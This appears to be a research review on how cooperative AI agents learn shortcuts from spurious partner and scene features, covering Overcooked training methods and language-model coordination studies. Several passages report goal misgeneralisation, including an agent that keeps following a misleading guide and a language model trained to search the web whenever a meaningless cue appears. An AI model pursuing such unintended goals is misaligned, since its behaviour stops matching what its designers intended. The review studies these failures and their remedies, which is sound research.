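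To test whether an agent uses information about its partner, researchers can remove that information from the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the removal has to erase every trace of that information and leave unrelated information intact. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that in games, researchers have to let play continue after a changed action instead of checking a single decision, because one changed action alters everything that follows.

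In Overcooked, this would mean erasing the partner's speed from the agent's memory throughout a game. If the agent then stopped giving partners the job they were faster at, it must have been using that information. The mid-episode change of partner is weaker evidence, because it alters the course of the game as well as the agent's memory of its partner.

In the ring, erasing information about the partner's direction from the representation may also erase information about the dish, so researchers would again need partners whose direction doesn't predict the dish.

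### Why ability is not intent

Most probing of partner representations measures skill, which cannot distinguish equally able partners with different intentions. For example, two cooks can work at the same speed but walk around the ring in opposite directions, and the learning agent has to respond to them differently. Zhang and colleagues examined how well CECP's internal representation reveals a partner's stage of training, which is closer to skill than to intent.

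A partner's actions may not show whether ability or intent explains them. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) describe a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may be unable to lift it or may prefer to do something else.

The CE-CM method estimates what a partner can do and uses the estimate in new tasks. After each task, it draws 500 possible lists of abilities and works out how the team would have acted if each list were true. It keeps the lists for which the predicted behavior resembles what the team did, and uses them to estimate each ability.

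In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the estimates of which ones a partner had were almost perfect after five tasks. The share of the robot's actions that its partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% for a capable partner and below 5% for one with few abilities. Action costs in this household rank the plans clearly, so a partner's abilities largely determine what it will do.

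In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, the agent's estimates also improved, and it assigned its partner fewer impossible actions. But for two of the three types of partner, the share of corrected actions hardly changed. There are many good ways to make a meal, and the agent couldn't tell from its partner's abilities which one the partner would choose. Tisnikar and colleagues conclude that ability alone is not enough to predict behaviour. This result is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because the agent explicitly used its estimates to plan.

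They also collected 225 games from 15 people and tried to work out which actions the game had blocked for each player. CE-CM often failed because people didn't follow the single plan it predicted for each list of abilities. A second version, CE-CM-Div, compares their behaviour with up to 50 plans per list. The next table gives the errors of both versions. The last column gives the error from assuming that the person can do everything, on the assumption that error means the share of the ten abilities judged wrongly.

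| What the person could not do | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div | Assuming full ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.20 or 0.40 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

(The middle row has two possible values because "cut" may or may not include the separate abilities to use each of the two knives.) CE-CM-Div is much more accurate than CE-CM, but at best slightly better than assuming full ability. Estimating ability from how people play is evidently still difficult, even before an agent tries to infer their intent.

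### When the partner is the shortcut

An agent can also pay close attention to its partner and learn the wrong thing from it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training, an expert guide was often present and always visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the guide and to remember the route after the guide disappeared.

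The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, although it could observe that it was losing points, and it did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent is still competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They contrast it with an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent got stuck after they turned its view upside down.

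The guide's path was a spurious feature. The agent should have represented whether the guide was reliable, since that changes the best response, but the guide's reliability never varied in training. Seeing the lost points probably didn't help because, when an expert was present in training, the agent lost points only when it strayed from the expert's route, so the right response was to go back to following the expert.

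This agent followed its guide to the wrong spheres even though it had been trained to represent the guide. Its designers had added a prediction task that required its memory to track the guide's position, and *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) reports that agents without this task failed to solve even part of the game. A later paper on the same agent, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, describes a "social neuron" whose activity clearly indicates whether the guide is present. A probe for the guide's presence would therefore succeed even while the agent was making this mistake.

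The agent did much better with a noisy expert than with a misleading guide. It could still follow an expert when half of the expert's movements were random, although it had never trained with one like that. A noisy expert still heads for the right spheres, so following it remains a good policy.

The agent's designers blamed the near-perfect experts used in training and suggested adding noisy guides and guides with other goals. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training fixed a similar mistake in CoinRun, but they did not report retraining this agent.

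Partner features can also mislead more recent systems. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 language-model agents to make a joint decision, such as electing a leader. When the agents could see each member's model family, they split by family, although none gained from favouring its own. The splits followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them or replaced them with colours. With labels visible, the success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

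The labels did not affect the best response, so the agents were reacting to a strategically irrelevant feature of their partners. But the experiment doesn't show that favouring a matching label had ever earned the models a reward, so it is unclear whether this is the kind of shortcut the sphere-visiting agent learned. The river-crossing agents that chose rowing partners by colour are closer to that case, since colour predicted good rowing in most of their training communities.

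Some recent models are good at deciding how far to rely on a partner. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven language models in 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to trust, check or help an unreliable partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all three decisions in 97% of the scenarios, and the other models did so in 57% to 82%.

Many of the models' mistakes came after they had responded to the right evidence. Across 36 pairs of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice whenever the evidence called for a change and otherwise kept it, but it made the best available choice in both scenarios in only 86% of the pairs. For example, it bought protection after a partner succeeded, when only a failure would have justified the purchase.

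In one group of scenarios, the models also bought 108 unnecessary tests of a partner. Of these, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved a later decision. The scenarios were easier than an unfamiliar kitchen in that the models did not have to discover which features of a partner mattered. The instructions explained how partners behaved and what each choice cost.

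## Can varied training do the job without a model of the partner?

Varied training can break many of the correlations that shortcuts depend on, even if the agent has no explicit model of its partner. An agent stops relying on a spurious feature once it has trained on enough episodes in which that feature is misleading. Those episodes can come from varying the partners, the kitchen layouts or what the agent sees. Each method produces only some of these episodes, so each leaves some shortcuts intact.

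### Hiding the misleading feature

The most direct remedy is to hide the spurious feature from the agent. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a single agent in CartPole, a game where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. The researchers added eight inputs to the four that describe the cart and pole. The added inputs revealed the best action during training but were pure noise in the test.

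| Version of the game | All 12 inputs: training | All 12 inputs: test | Four inputs: training | Four inputs: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Longer pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavier pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The scores show how much damage a shortcut can do. They are less informative about the remedy, which was certain to work because the researchers had added the misleading inputs themselves and knew which ones to hide.

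A kitchen designer rarely has that knowledge, and it wouldn't always help. In the ring kitchen, the dish on the top counter is a misleading clue to the partner's direction, but the agent needs to see dishes to serve soup. Masking suits features with no other use, such as the players' colours in the river-crossing game.

### Varying the partner

Fictitious co-play, from 2021, keeps the scene fixed and varies the partner. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights. They used three versions of each as partners for the learning agent: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. They meant the different starting weights to produce different conventions, and the earlier versions to represent less skilled cooks.

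The next table shows the average number of soups delivered per game for each mix of training partners. In the last column, the partners' networks also varied in size and in whether they had memory.

| Test partner | All three versions | Fully trained only | Fully trained only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
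| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Adding the weaker cooks to training more than doubled the agent's score when it was paired with the model of human play. A fully trained partner reliably does its share, so an agent that trains only with such partners can learn to wait at a pot because someone has always filled it. A beginner doesn't always fill the pot, so an agent that also trains with beginners finds that waiting doesn't always work.

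Untrained partners do little to solve the dish problem, though. One may drop a dish on the top counter, but it then wanders about instead of walking round the ring, so the agent gets hardly any practice at choosing a direction. The agent needs competent partners with different habits to get that practice.

The number of partners matters here. Suppose half of them walk clockwise, and each partner's other habits are independent coin tosses. With six partners, the chance that a given habit matches the direction perfectly, either always or never accompanying the clockwise ones, is

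$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6=\tfrac{1}{32}$$

If the partners have 100 such habits, about three will be perfect cues by luck. With 32 partners, the chance that any given habit is a perfect cue by luck is below one in a billion.

Real partners are not fully independent of each other. *PopGen* (2026) points out that separate self-play runs can converge on the same convention. The population is then nearly uniform, and an agent that trains with it is as brittle as a single self-play agent. Adding more partners of the same kind doesn't help if they all share a convention, such as leaving a dish in the same place.

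*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* produces variety more deliberately. Its method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), picks states from earlier games and trains partners to do the task while staying away from them. When the team reaches state $s'$, the training reward is

$$\tilde r=r-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s\in\tilde S}\frac{1}{\lVert s'-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}$$

Here $r$ is the usual reward, $\tilde S$ is the set of blocked states (often just one), $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty grows as the team gets closer to a blocked state. The learning agent gets the ordinary reward and isn't told which states its partner is avoiding. It plays about half its games with a copy of itself and half with one of these partners.

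SBC could partly break the link between a dish on the top counter and a clockwise partner. If the blocked state has a dish there, a clockwise partner has to leave its dish elsewhere, so the agent meets a clockwise partner with no dish on that counter. SBC would probably block such states fairly often, because it gradually favours states that the team can avoid with little loss. But the penalty gives a counter-clockwise partner no particular reason to start leaving dishes on the top counter, so a dish there could remain a perfect sign of a clockwise partner.

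In one test, four agents had to reach four goals, one each, and could divide the goals among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained with fictitious co-play scored 987 with copies of themselves and 236 with strangers, while SBC's agents scored 982 and 957. The next table gives self-play and cross-play scores in Overcooked, including scores for CEC, which varies the kitchen instead of the partner.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Fictitious co-play | CEC | SBC |
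|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |

SBC also scored highest with people in all five standard layouts. The researchers tuned its settings for each environment, which gave it some advantage. Part of its cross-play lead comes from skill, since its agents also scored higher with copies of themselves than the other agents did in three of the four layouts.

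### Varying the kitchen

Cross-environment Cooperation (CEC), a method by Jha and colleagues, trains an agent with a copy of itself on many different tasks. For Overcooked, a generator takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the pots, dispensers and serving counters at random, and rotates the result half the time. It can make about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. The researchers removed the five standard arrangements from training to use them as tests.

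Agents that had trained in one kitchen scored nothing in 100 new ones, even when they had trained with varied partners. The CEC agents coped with the new kitchens, and on average they also did better with strangers in the five standard layouts than agents that had trained there with fictitious co-play. (The comparison in the table above went the other way in three of four layouts, so the ranking depends on how the researchers train each method.)

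In a study with 80 people, CEC scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. E3T trains in the test kitchen with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and it learns to predict that partner's actions. People still rated CEC as more adaptable than E3T and collided with it less.

Varying the kitchen breaks links that depend on a place, though links that depend on a habit may survive. In a new kitchen, the top counter may hold a pot or be far from anyone's route, so a dish there no longer means what it did before. But if the agent's copy always puts a dish beside the nearest pot before it walks clockwise, it can do this in every kitchen, and the agent can keep using the dish to predict that move.

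A simpler game from the same study suggests that some conventions survive varied training. Two agents on a small grid have to reach different green squares. Agents trained by self-play in a fixed arrangement often fail with strangers, because both may head for the same square. CEC agents, which trained with shuffled positions, scored 0.931 with strangers in that arrangement, where a perfect pair would score 0.955. Jha and colleagues then added a pair of pink squares that were worth just as much, so the agents also had to settle on a colour. The CEC score fell to 0.404, which was better than fictitious co-play's 0.251 but still poor.

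CEC may also generalise to new kitchens less well than its results suggest. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024, since revised) object in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* that CEC trains on variations of its own test layouts. They retrained CEC agents and tested them in 32 other kitchens, including mirrored, rotated and squeezed versions of a simple square room. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 games. Agents trained on kitchens from a different random generator averaged 13 points. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, but it suggests that agents can rely on familiar layouts much as they rely on a familiar dish.

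### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-Play takes aim at choices that have no right answer. It needs a list $\Phi$ of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In each episode, it applies a random relabelling $\phi$ to the partner's policy and trains the agent to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))$$

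where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a lever game in which nine levers pay 1 point and a tenth pays 0.9. Strangers trained in self-play each settle on one of the nine and match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-Play shuffles the nine identical levers between the players, so the agents learn to choose the tenth and earn 0.9 even with strangers.

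Whether mirroring stops the dish from being a clue depends on where the partner leaves it. In a ring kitchen with left-right symmetry, mirroring turns a clockwise partner who leaves a dish in the middle of the top counter into a counter-clockwise partner who leaves it in the same place. The agent meets both, so it can no longer infer the partner's direction from the dish. But if the clockwise partner leaves its dish on the left-hand counter, mirroring moves the dish to the right as well as reversing the direction, so the agent can still infer the direction from which side the dish is on. Other-Play also can't use mirroring if even one pot is out of place, because the kitchen is then no longer symmetric.

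Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that the designer has to supply the symmetries, and that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a hierarchy of policies at the same time, each learning to play with the one below it. This gave competitive results in Hanabi without a list of symmetries.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) changes how agents interpret each other's past moves. An agent learns as though all earlier moves came from a fixed reference policy, such as one that acts at random, while all later moves will come from the policy it is now learning. With a random reference policy, a hint in Hanabi conveys only its literal content, because a random player would attach no private meaning to it. Repeating the procedure with each new policy as the reference adds one step of reasoning at a time and brings back some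 conventions in a controlled way. In three-player Hanabi, the policy from every round did better than Other-Play, both in cross-play and with a bot that imitates people.

With a random reference policy, the agent would infer nothing about the partner's direction from a dish. It would also infer nothing from the partner's last few steps, because it would treat those as random too. The method therefore removes useful clues to a partner's habits along with the misleading ones.

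Removing conventions can leave agents with no basis for coordinating. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which two players have to pick the same card out of five. They get seven steps to point at cards and then choose in private. Random relabelling stops agents from always picking the red card or the leftmost one, but it doesn't help them agree on another card.

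The MATE method adds a signal from the partner by giving each agent its partner's latest attention map as an input. The partner's network produces this map, which shows how strongly it is using each part of the scene. An extra loss trains each agent to attend to the objects that its partner will attend to next. Training requires a detector that finds the relevant objects.

| Agent in the card game | With its training partner | With a stranger |
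|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 1.00 | chance (0.20) |
| Other-Play | chance | chance |
| MATE | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| MATE without relabelling | 1.00 | chance |

Without the partner's map, MATE did no better than Other-Play, and without the extra loss it performed at chance level. All three parts were necessary. The relabelling broke the old conventions, and the map and the extra loss let the players reach a new agreement in each game.

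The advantage was smaller in Demo Cook Simple, one of the OvercookedV2 kitchens with a hidden recipe. With strangers, MATE scored 132, ordinary self-play with a large bonus for random actions scored 125, and Other-Play scored 117. Other-Play had scored only 47 there in the study by Gessler and colleagues. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to centring each agent's view on the agent itself, which removed conventions that depended on fixed positions in the kitchen.

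MATE doesn't target the dish link, and its loss can encourage agents to attend to a dish because a dish is a relevant object. The method also requires access to the partner's attention, which a person can't supply directly, and the researchers tested it only with other AI agents. It already includes a simple kind of partner prediction, since it trains agents to anticipate where the partner will look.

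### Varying partners and kitchens together

Varied partners and varied kitchens break different links, which is a reason to combine them. But when Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partners to CEC's varied kitchens, the average cross-play score in the five standard layouts fell from 131 to 28. The learning curves suggest that the agents needed larger networks or more training to handle so much variation.

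Zhang and colleagues made the combination work with Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first trained self-play agents across CEC's generated kitchens. They froze six of these agents, each at an early, a middle and a late stage of training, and trained the learning agent with them in varied kitchens. The agent has memory, in the form of a recurrent network that condenses the game so far into a code $z$. A policy chooses actions based on $z$, and a second network uses $z$ and the agent's own action $a_t$ to predict the next state. Training maximises

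$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z,a_t)\big]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average return over partners and kitchens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction error.

Overcooked's rules are deterministic, so for a network that has learned the rules and is given the current state and the agent's own action, only the partner's action is left to predict. CECP therefore involves predicting the partner's action, although its code receives no label for the partner's strategy.

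One experiment tested the two kinds of variety separately, using a foraging game in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play with fixed goals failed when the goals moved. CEC agents handled new goals well with a familiar partner but did worse with a new one, and when both the partner and the goals were new, they earned about half as much as CECP agents. Varying the environment had not stopped CEC agents from forming conventions about which goal to choose, whereas CECP agents had met several such conventions in training.

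In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues compared CECP with CEC and several methods that train separately for each layout. CECP had the highest average cross-play score over the five standard layouts, although it had never trained on those exact layouts. It also beat CEC in 100 other new kitchens, where the single-layout methods failed. These kitchens came from the same kind of generator as the training kitchens, so Ruhdorfer and colleagues' objection to CEC applies here too.

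CECP also scored highest in the study with 73 people, each of whom played one 200-step game with each method's agent in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They rated CECP as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other five agents.

This advantage didn't come from an unusually varied set of partners. Zhang and colleagues measured variety by how much knowing which partner is playing reduces uncertainty about its action in a given state. (MEP rewards partners for acting differently from each other, and CoMeDi, the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trains them to follow incompatible conventions.)

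| Layout | CECP | Fictitious co-play | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.456 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.493 |
| All five layouts | 0.299 | 0.309 | 0.336 | 0.429 |

CECP's partners were the least varied in both layouts of the human study, yet CECP scored highest there. The varied kitchens, the prediction task or both must have compensated. The measure of variety also doesn't capture the correlations that matter most for shortcuts. Partners can act in very different ways and still all leave a dish on the top counter exactly when they walk clockwise.

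### What a partner representation adds

One of the agents that CECP beat, PACE, does have an explicit partner representation. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. It trains a network to guess which training partner is present from the record $C$ of what the agent has seen and done. The agent then receives a bonus equal to the probability the network gives to the correct partner $\psi$. This bonus is meant to raise $I(\psi;C)$, the mutual information between the partner and the record.

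The bonus encourages the agent to find out about its partner. In PACE's version of Overcooked, a wall hides part of the kitchen, and the agent has to enter another room to watch its partner work. Watching earns no task reward by itself, so agents trained on that reward alone soon learn not to go. Varying the partners wouldn't help if the agent never watched them.

But an agent trained with PACE can take the same shortcut as agents trained with other methods. If one training partner walks clockwise and leaves a dish, and the other does neither, the agent can identify the partner from the dish alone and earn the full bonus. The bonus also rewards the agent for recognising quirks that don't affect the best response.

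CECP's win over PACE doesn't settle whether identifying the partner is useful. PACE trained in one layout at a time, while CECP trained in varied kitchens. PACE is also designed to let an agent learn about a partner in early games and use that knowledge in later ones, but people played only one game with each agent. It would be fairer to test an agent trained in varied kitchens with PACE's bonus added.

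Ablations provide better evidence. CECP did worse in cross-play without its prediction task, but that test doesn't show how much prediction matters compared with varied partners. SBC also includes a network that predicts the partner's actions, and its ablation compares the two using cross-play scores in Counter Circuit.

| Version of SBC | Score with strangers |
|---|---|
| Complete | 168 |
| Without predicting the partner's actions | 142 |
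| Without self-play partners | 69 |
| Without partners that avoid blocked states | 38 |

Removing prediction lowered the score by 26 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs (about 30). Removing the varied partners lowered it by 130. Prediction can also lower performance, as it did when Yang and colleagues added it to GAMMA's policy network. So prediction seems to help varied training in some designs, but cannot replace it.

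It is also unclear what information about partners CECP's code contains. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the partner's stage of training from the code. Its accuracy was above chance and improved during the game, but it did not improve in the same test on a CEC agent. In games with people, the players it classified as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was weak.

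The agents also act on something related to this information. CECP's choice of a different pot for a less trained partner is one example. In 8,000 games with partners from each stage, the agents' actions in a given state were more closely related to the partner's actual stage than to shuffled stage labels. This held for all eight agents in all five layouts. However, the agents might be remembering how much soup the team has made rather than the partner's skill itself.

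Zhang and colleagues conclude that the code captures a partner's broad level of skill rather than what that partner is about to do. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some of the partners in their study set off clockwise with an onion and others counter-clockwise. A sharper test would be whether a classifier can predict that direction from the code before the partner moves, in games where no object in the kitchen reveals it.

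Once training is varied, a partner representation is most useful when several plans are equally good and only the partner's behaviour can show which one to follow. The card game is the clearest case. In simpler games, memory may be enough. CEC agents have no separate partner model, but without memory they never earned a positive reward in the game with the green squares. No study has yet shown that memory or a partner representation can stop agents from relying on a correlation that held in every training episode.

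## Do language-model agents take the same shortcuts?

Language-model agents might take the same shortcuts, but no one seems to have tested this directly in a team. A language model trained with reinforcement learning on a single-agent task learned to follow an irrelevant cue, and models in teams respond to wording and labels that shouldn't matter. However, many of the failures reported in teams look more like agents following different conventions than shortcuts.

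### What pretraining changes

Most of the agents discussed so far are small networks that learned one game from scratch, with partners their designers chose. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge range of sources (pretraining), and developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It often starts a cooperative task with no practice. A prompt describes the rules, and the model either picks its moves one by one or writes a program that picks them.

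Shortcuts are harder to identify in language-model agents. In the ring kitchen, we can count how often a dish accompanied a clockwise partner in training, but we can't do this kind of count for all of a language model's training text. So when the model responds to an irrelevant feature, we usually don't know whether that feature ever predicted the right action.

Words are also features for a language model, because it has been exposed to words like "red" and "blue" in many contexts, whereas a small network treats them as arbitrary inputs. A language model can also learn about its partner from messages or a description in the prompt, as well as from the partner's moves. It may therefore have less to infer, but it can misinterpret the text.

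### A cue that triggers a web search

The clearest evidence of a learned shortcut comes from single agents. *Spurious Tool Use* trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. The researchers added a meaningless cue, such as a line naming a web index, to all the factual questions, then tested the model on new mathematics problems with and without the cue. Only the cue differed, so any extra searching must have come from it.

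The table shows how often the model searched the web, in percent, on two sets of mathematics problems. Each cue had its own training run.

| Cue | DeepMath: with cue | Without | GSM8K: with cue | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Line naming a web index | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Tag reading "reference" | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

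In models trained without cues, adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. The shortcut could also be hard to detect from accuracy scores. On GSM8K, the web-index line raised the search rate by 39 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, because the model could ignore what it found and still solve the problem.

Adding programming cues to the mathematics problems in training had no clear effect on how often the model ran code for factual questions. The researchers think this is because the model never got better at the mathematics. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. If a model hasn't learned to use a tool well, it has no successful habit for the cue to trigger.

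The meaning of the cue mattered too. When the researchers attached the programming cues to the factual questions instead, searching rose by at most 3.5 points. So pretraining may help determine which shortcuts are easy to learn, because a model that has often seen "reference" near sources needs little training to connect the word with searching. A dish on a counter has no such prior association with walking clockwise.

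The shortcut also depended on how reliable the cue was. With the answer-tag cue, searching on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when the cue always accompanied factual questions, by about 12 points when it accompanied them 80% or 90% of the time, and not at all at 70%. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

To correct this, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. This cut the effect of the cue to 0.3 points or less without lowering accuracy. The method would be harder to use in a team. A mathematics problem contains enough information to judge that a search won't help, but judging whether an agent should walk clockwise requires information about what its partner is about to do. Designers who script the training partners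 could supply that information.

### Solving a maze together

*The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 language models from 2025 and earlier on a maze task that they could do alone or in pairs. In pairs, each agent got a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents talked freely and had to agree on every move. For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps.

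Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two partial maps. Almost every model did worse when working with a copy of itself than it had alone. Performance often dropped the most for small models trained to imitate larger ones. *CooperBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming, where pairs of agents had a success rate 30% lower on average than one agent doing both halves of the work.

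In mixed pairs, the order of speaking mattered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal. In one conversation that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its style and no longer tried to establish the whole map. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker models, although o3 had seen only its own half of the maze.

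These failures can come from clashing conventions, so they don't show that the models misread each other's intentions. In one example, two copies of Grok 3 both wrote positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other put the column first. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), mean the same thing in either order, so they didn't expose the mistake. Across a large sample of conversations, pairs that established shared terms, such as where the start was, tended to do better. This fits the success of o3's opening messages, which set out a coordinate system.

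### The same game in different words

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, reworded a game without changing its payoffs. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light for Bob, who has to guess the animal. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong guess loses 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can instead quit for a small reward.

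Unlike the bulbs in the Button Game, the light has no built-in meaning. If Bob reads it as Alice intended with probability $p$, and guesses, the expected score is

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

This is better than 5 only if $p$ is above 0.75. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, the expected score is zero, so Alice should remove the wall.

Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned it on to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and both justified their choice as the usual or natural one. Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so it gave Bob no information about the animal.

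The researchers then replaced "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue", and separately translated the game into German. Neither change affects the best move, but both changed how several models played. With coloured lights, GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B less often. In a third version, the researchers told each model that its partner was an identical copy. This is relevant because a copy might share the model's code, but the models used the information badly. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and now always turned the light on.

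Newer models are not reliably better. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 11%.

Alphabetical order is the closest thing to a misleading feature of the joint state. In another game, the first player has card 1 or 2 and can signal which by playing A or C. The researchers asked models to write programs for two versions of this game. In the symmetric version, pairing A with 1 and C with 2 works as well as pairing A with 2 and C with 1. In the original, only the second pairing earns the full 10 points.

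| Version | Average score with its own program | Average score with another model's program |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric: either pairing works | 9.87 | 9.53 |
| Original: only the reverse pairing is best | 9.48 | 6.48 |

In the symmetric version, alphabetical order helps strangers agree on an otherwise arbitrary choice. In the original version, the payoffs already determine the best pairing, but some programs still followed the alphabet, which made the mixed pairs do worse. Following the alphabet isn't clearly a shortcut in the sense used for the ring kitchen, because we don't know whether the models were ever rewarded for it in training.

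Hayler and colleagues also added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. With it, every pairing of four models in the cat-and-dog game scored exactly 5. But when Grok 4.1 Fast played a similar game for ten rounds with a copy of itself, the same instruction lowered its score from 96 to 50, because the model gave up points for certainty in every round instead of working out a code with its partner.

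### Labels, predictions and abilities

Del Giudice and colleagues found that model-family labels divided the groups they studied, even when the labels were shuffled. These labels are a cue about the partner rather than the scene. The models were poor at noticing false labels. When a prompt gave a model the wrong family and then asked for its family, the model repeated the false label in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%.

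Such effects can be smaller when a model's own points are at stake. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), models divided points between other agents. Among the twelve models that favoured their own group based only on a label, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could keep points for themselves. Agents in a team that shares a reward would also lose reward by choosing badly, so tests in which favouritism doesn't affect the agent's own reward may exaggerate the problem.

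Asking a model to predict what its partner will do doesn't necessarily help. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* tested two agents on 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates to the kitchen, using four language models. When the agents had to predict each other's next action before choosing their own, their success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. They also mentioned their partner much more often, so mentions are a poor measure of how well an agent understands its partner. The predictions used up part of a 250-token limit on each response, which may explain some of the loss. By contrast, letting the agents see what a partner in the same room was doing reduced wasted work for all four models.

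*NestRL* (2026) tests following and leading separately in a cooking task. An agent based on GPT-6.1 succeeded every time with partners that didn't adapt. It also coordinated well with adaptive partners that could make every recipe, because those partners could follow whichever recipe it chose. It struggled when it had to infer which recipes an adaptive partner could make, which is a failure to infer ability rather than intent.

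### Programs that work with strangers

The strongest evidence that language models can avoid brittle conventions comes from the coding agents that did well in the hidden-recipe kitchens. Chirra and colleagues worded the task description differently for each run, so programs that depended on the exact wording would tend to clash. The programs still worked well together, even when different models wrote them.

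Memorisation probably doesn't explain this. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method there when paired with programs from other runs. The coding agents also did well in two new kitchens. In one setting of Yokai, a cooperative card game, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 with each other, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method.

In Hanabi, the researchers tested the effect of giving a model a written description of its partner's conventions. With a bot that follows a set of conventions used by human players, the description raised the score of programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. The description made no consistent difference with other bots, which had learned from records of human games. A model can therefore skip much of the work of inferring a partner's strategy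 if it is given a description that matches how the partner plays.

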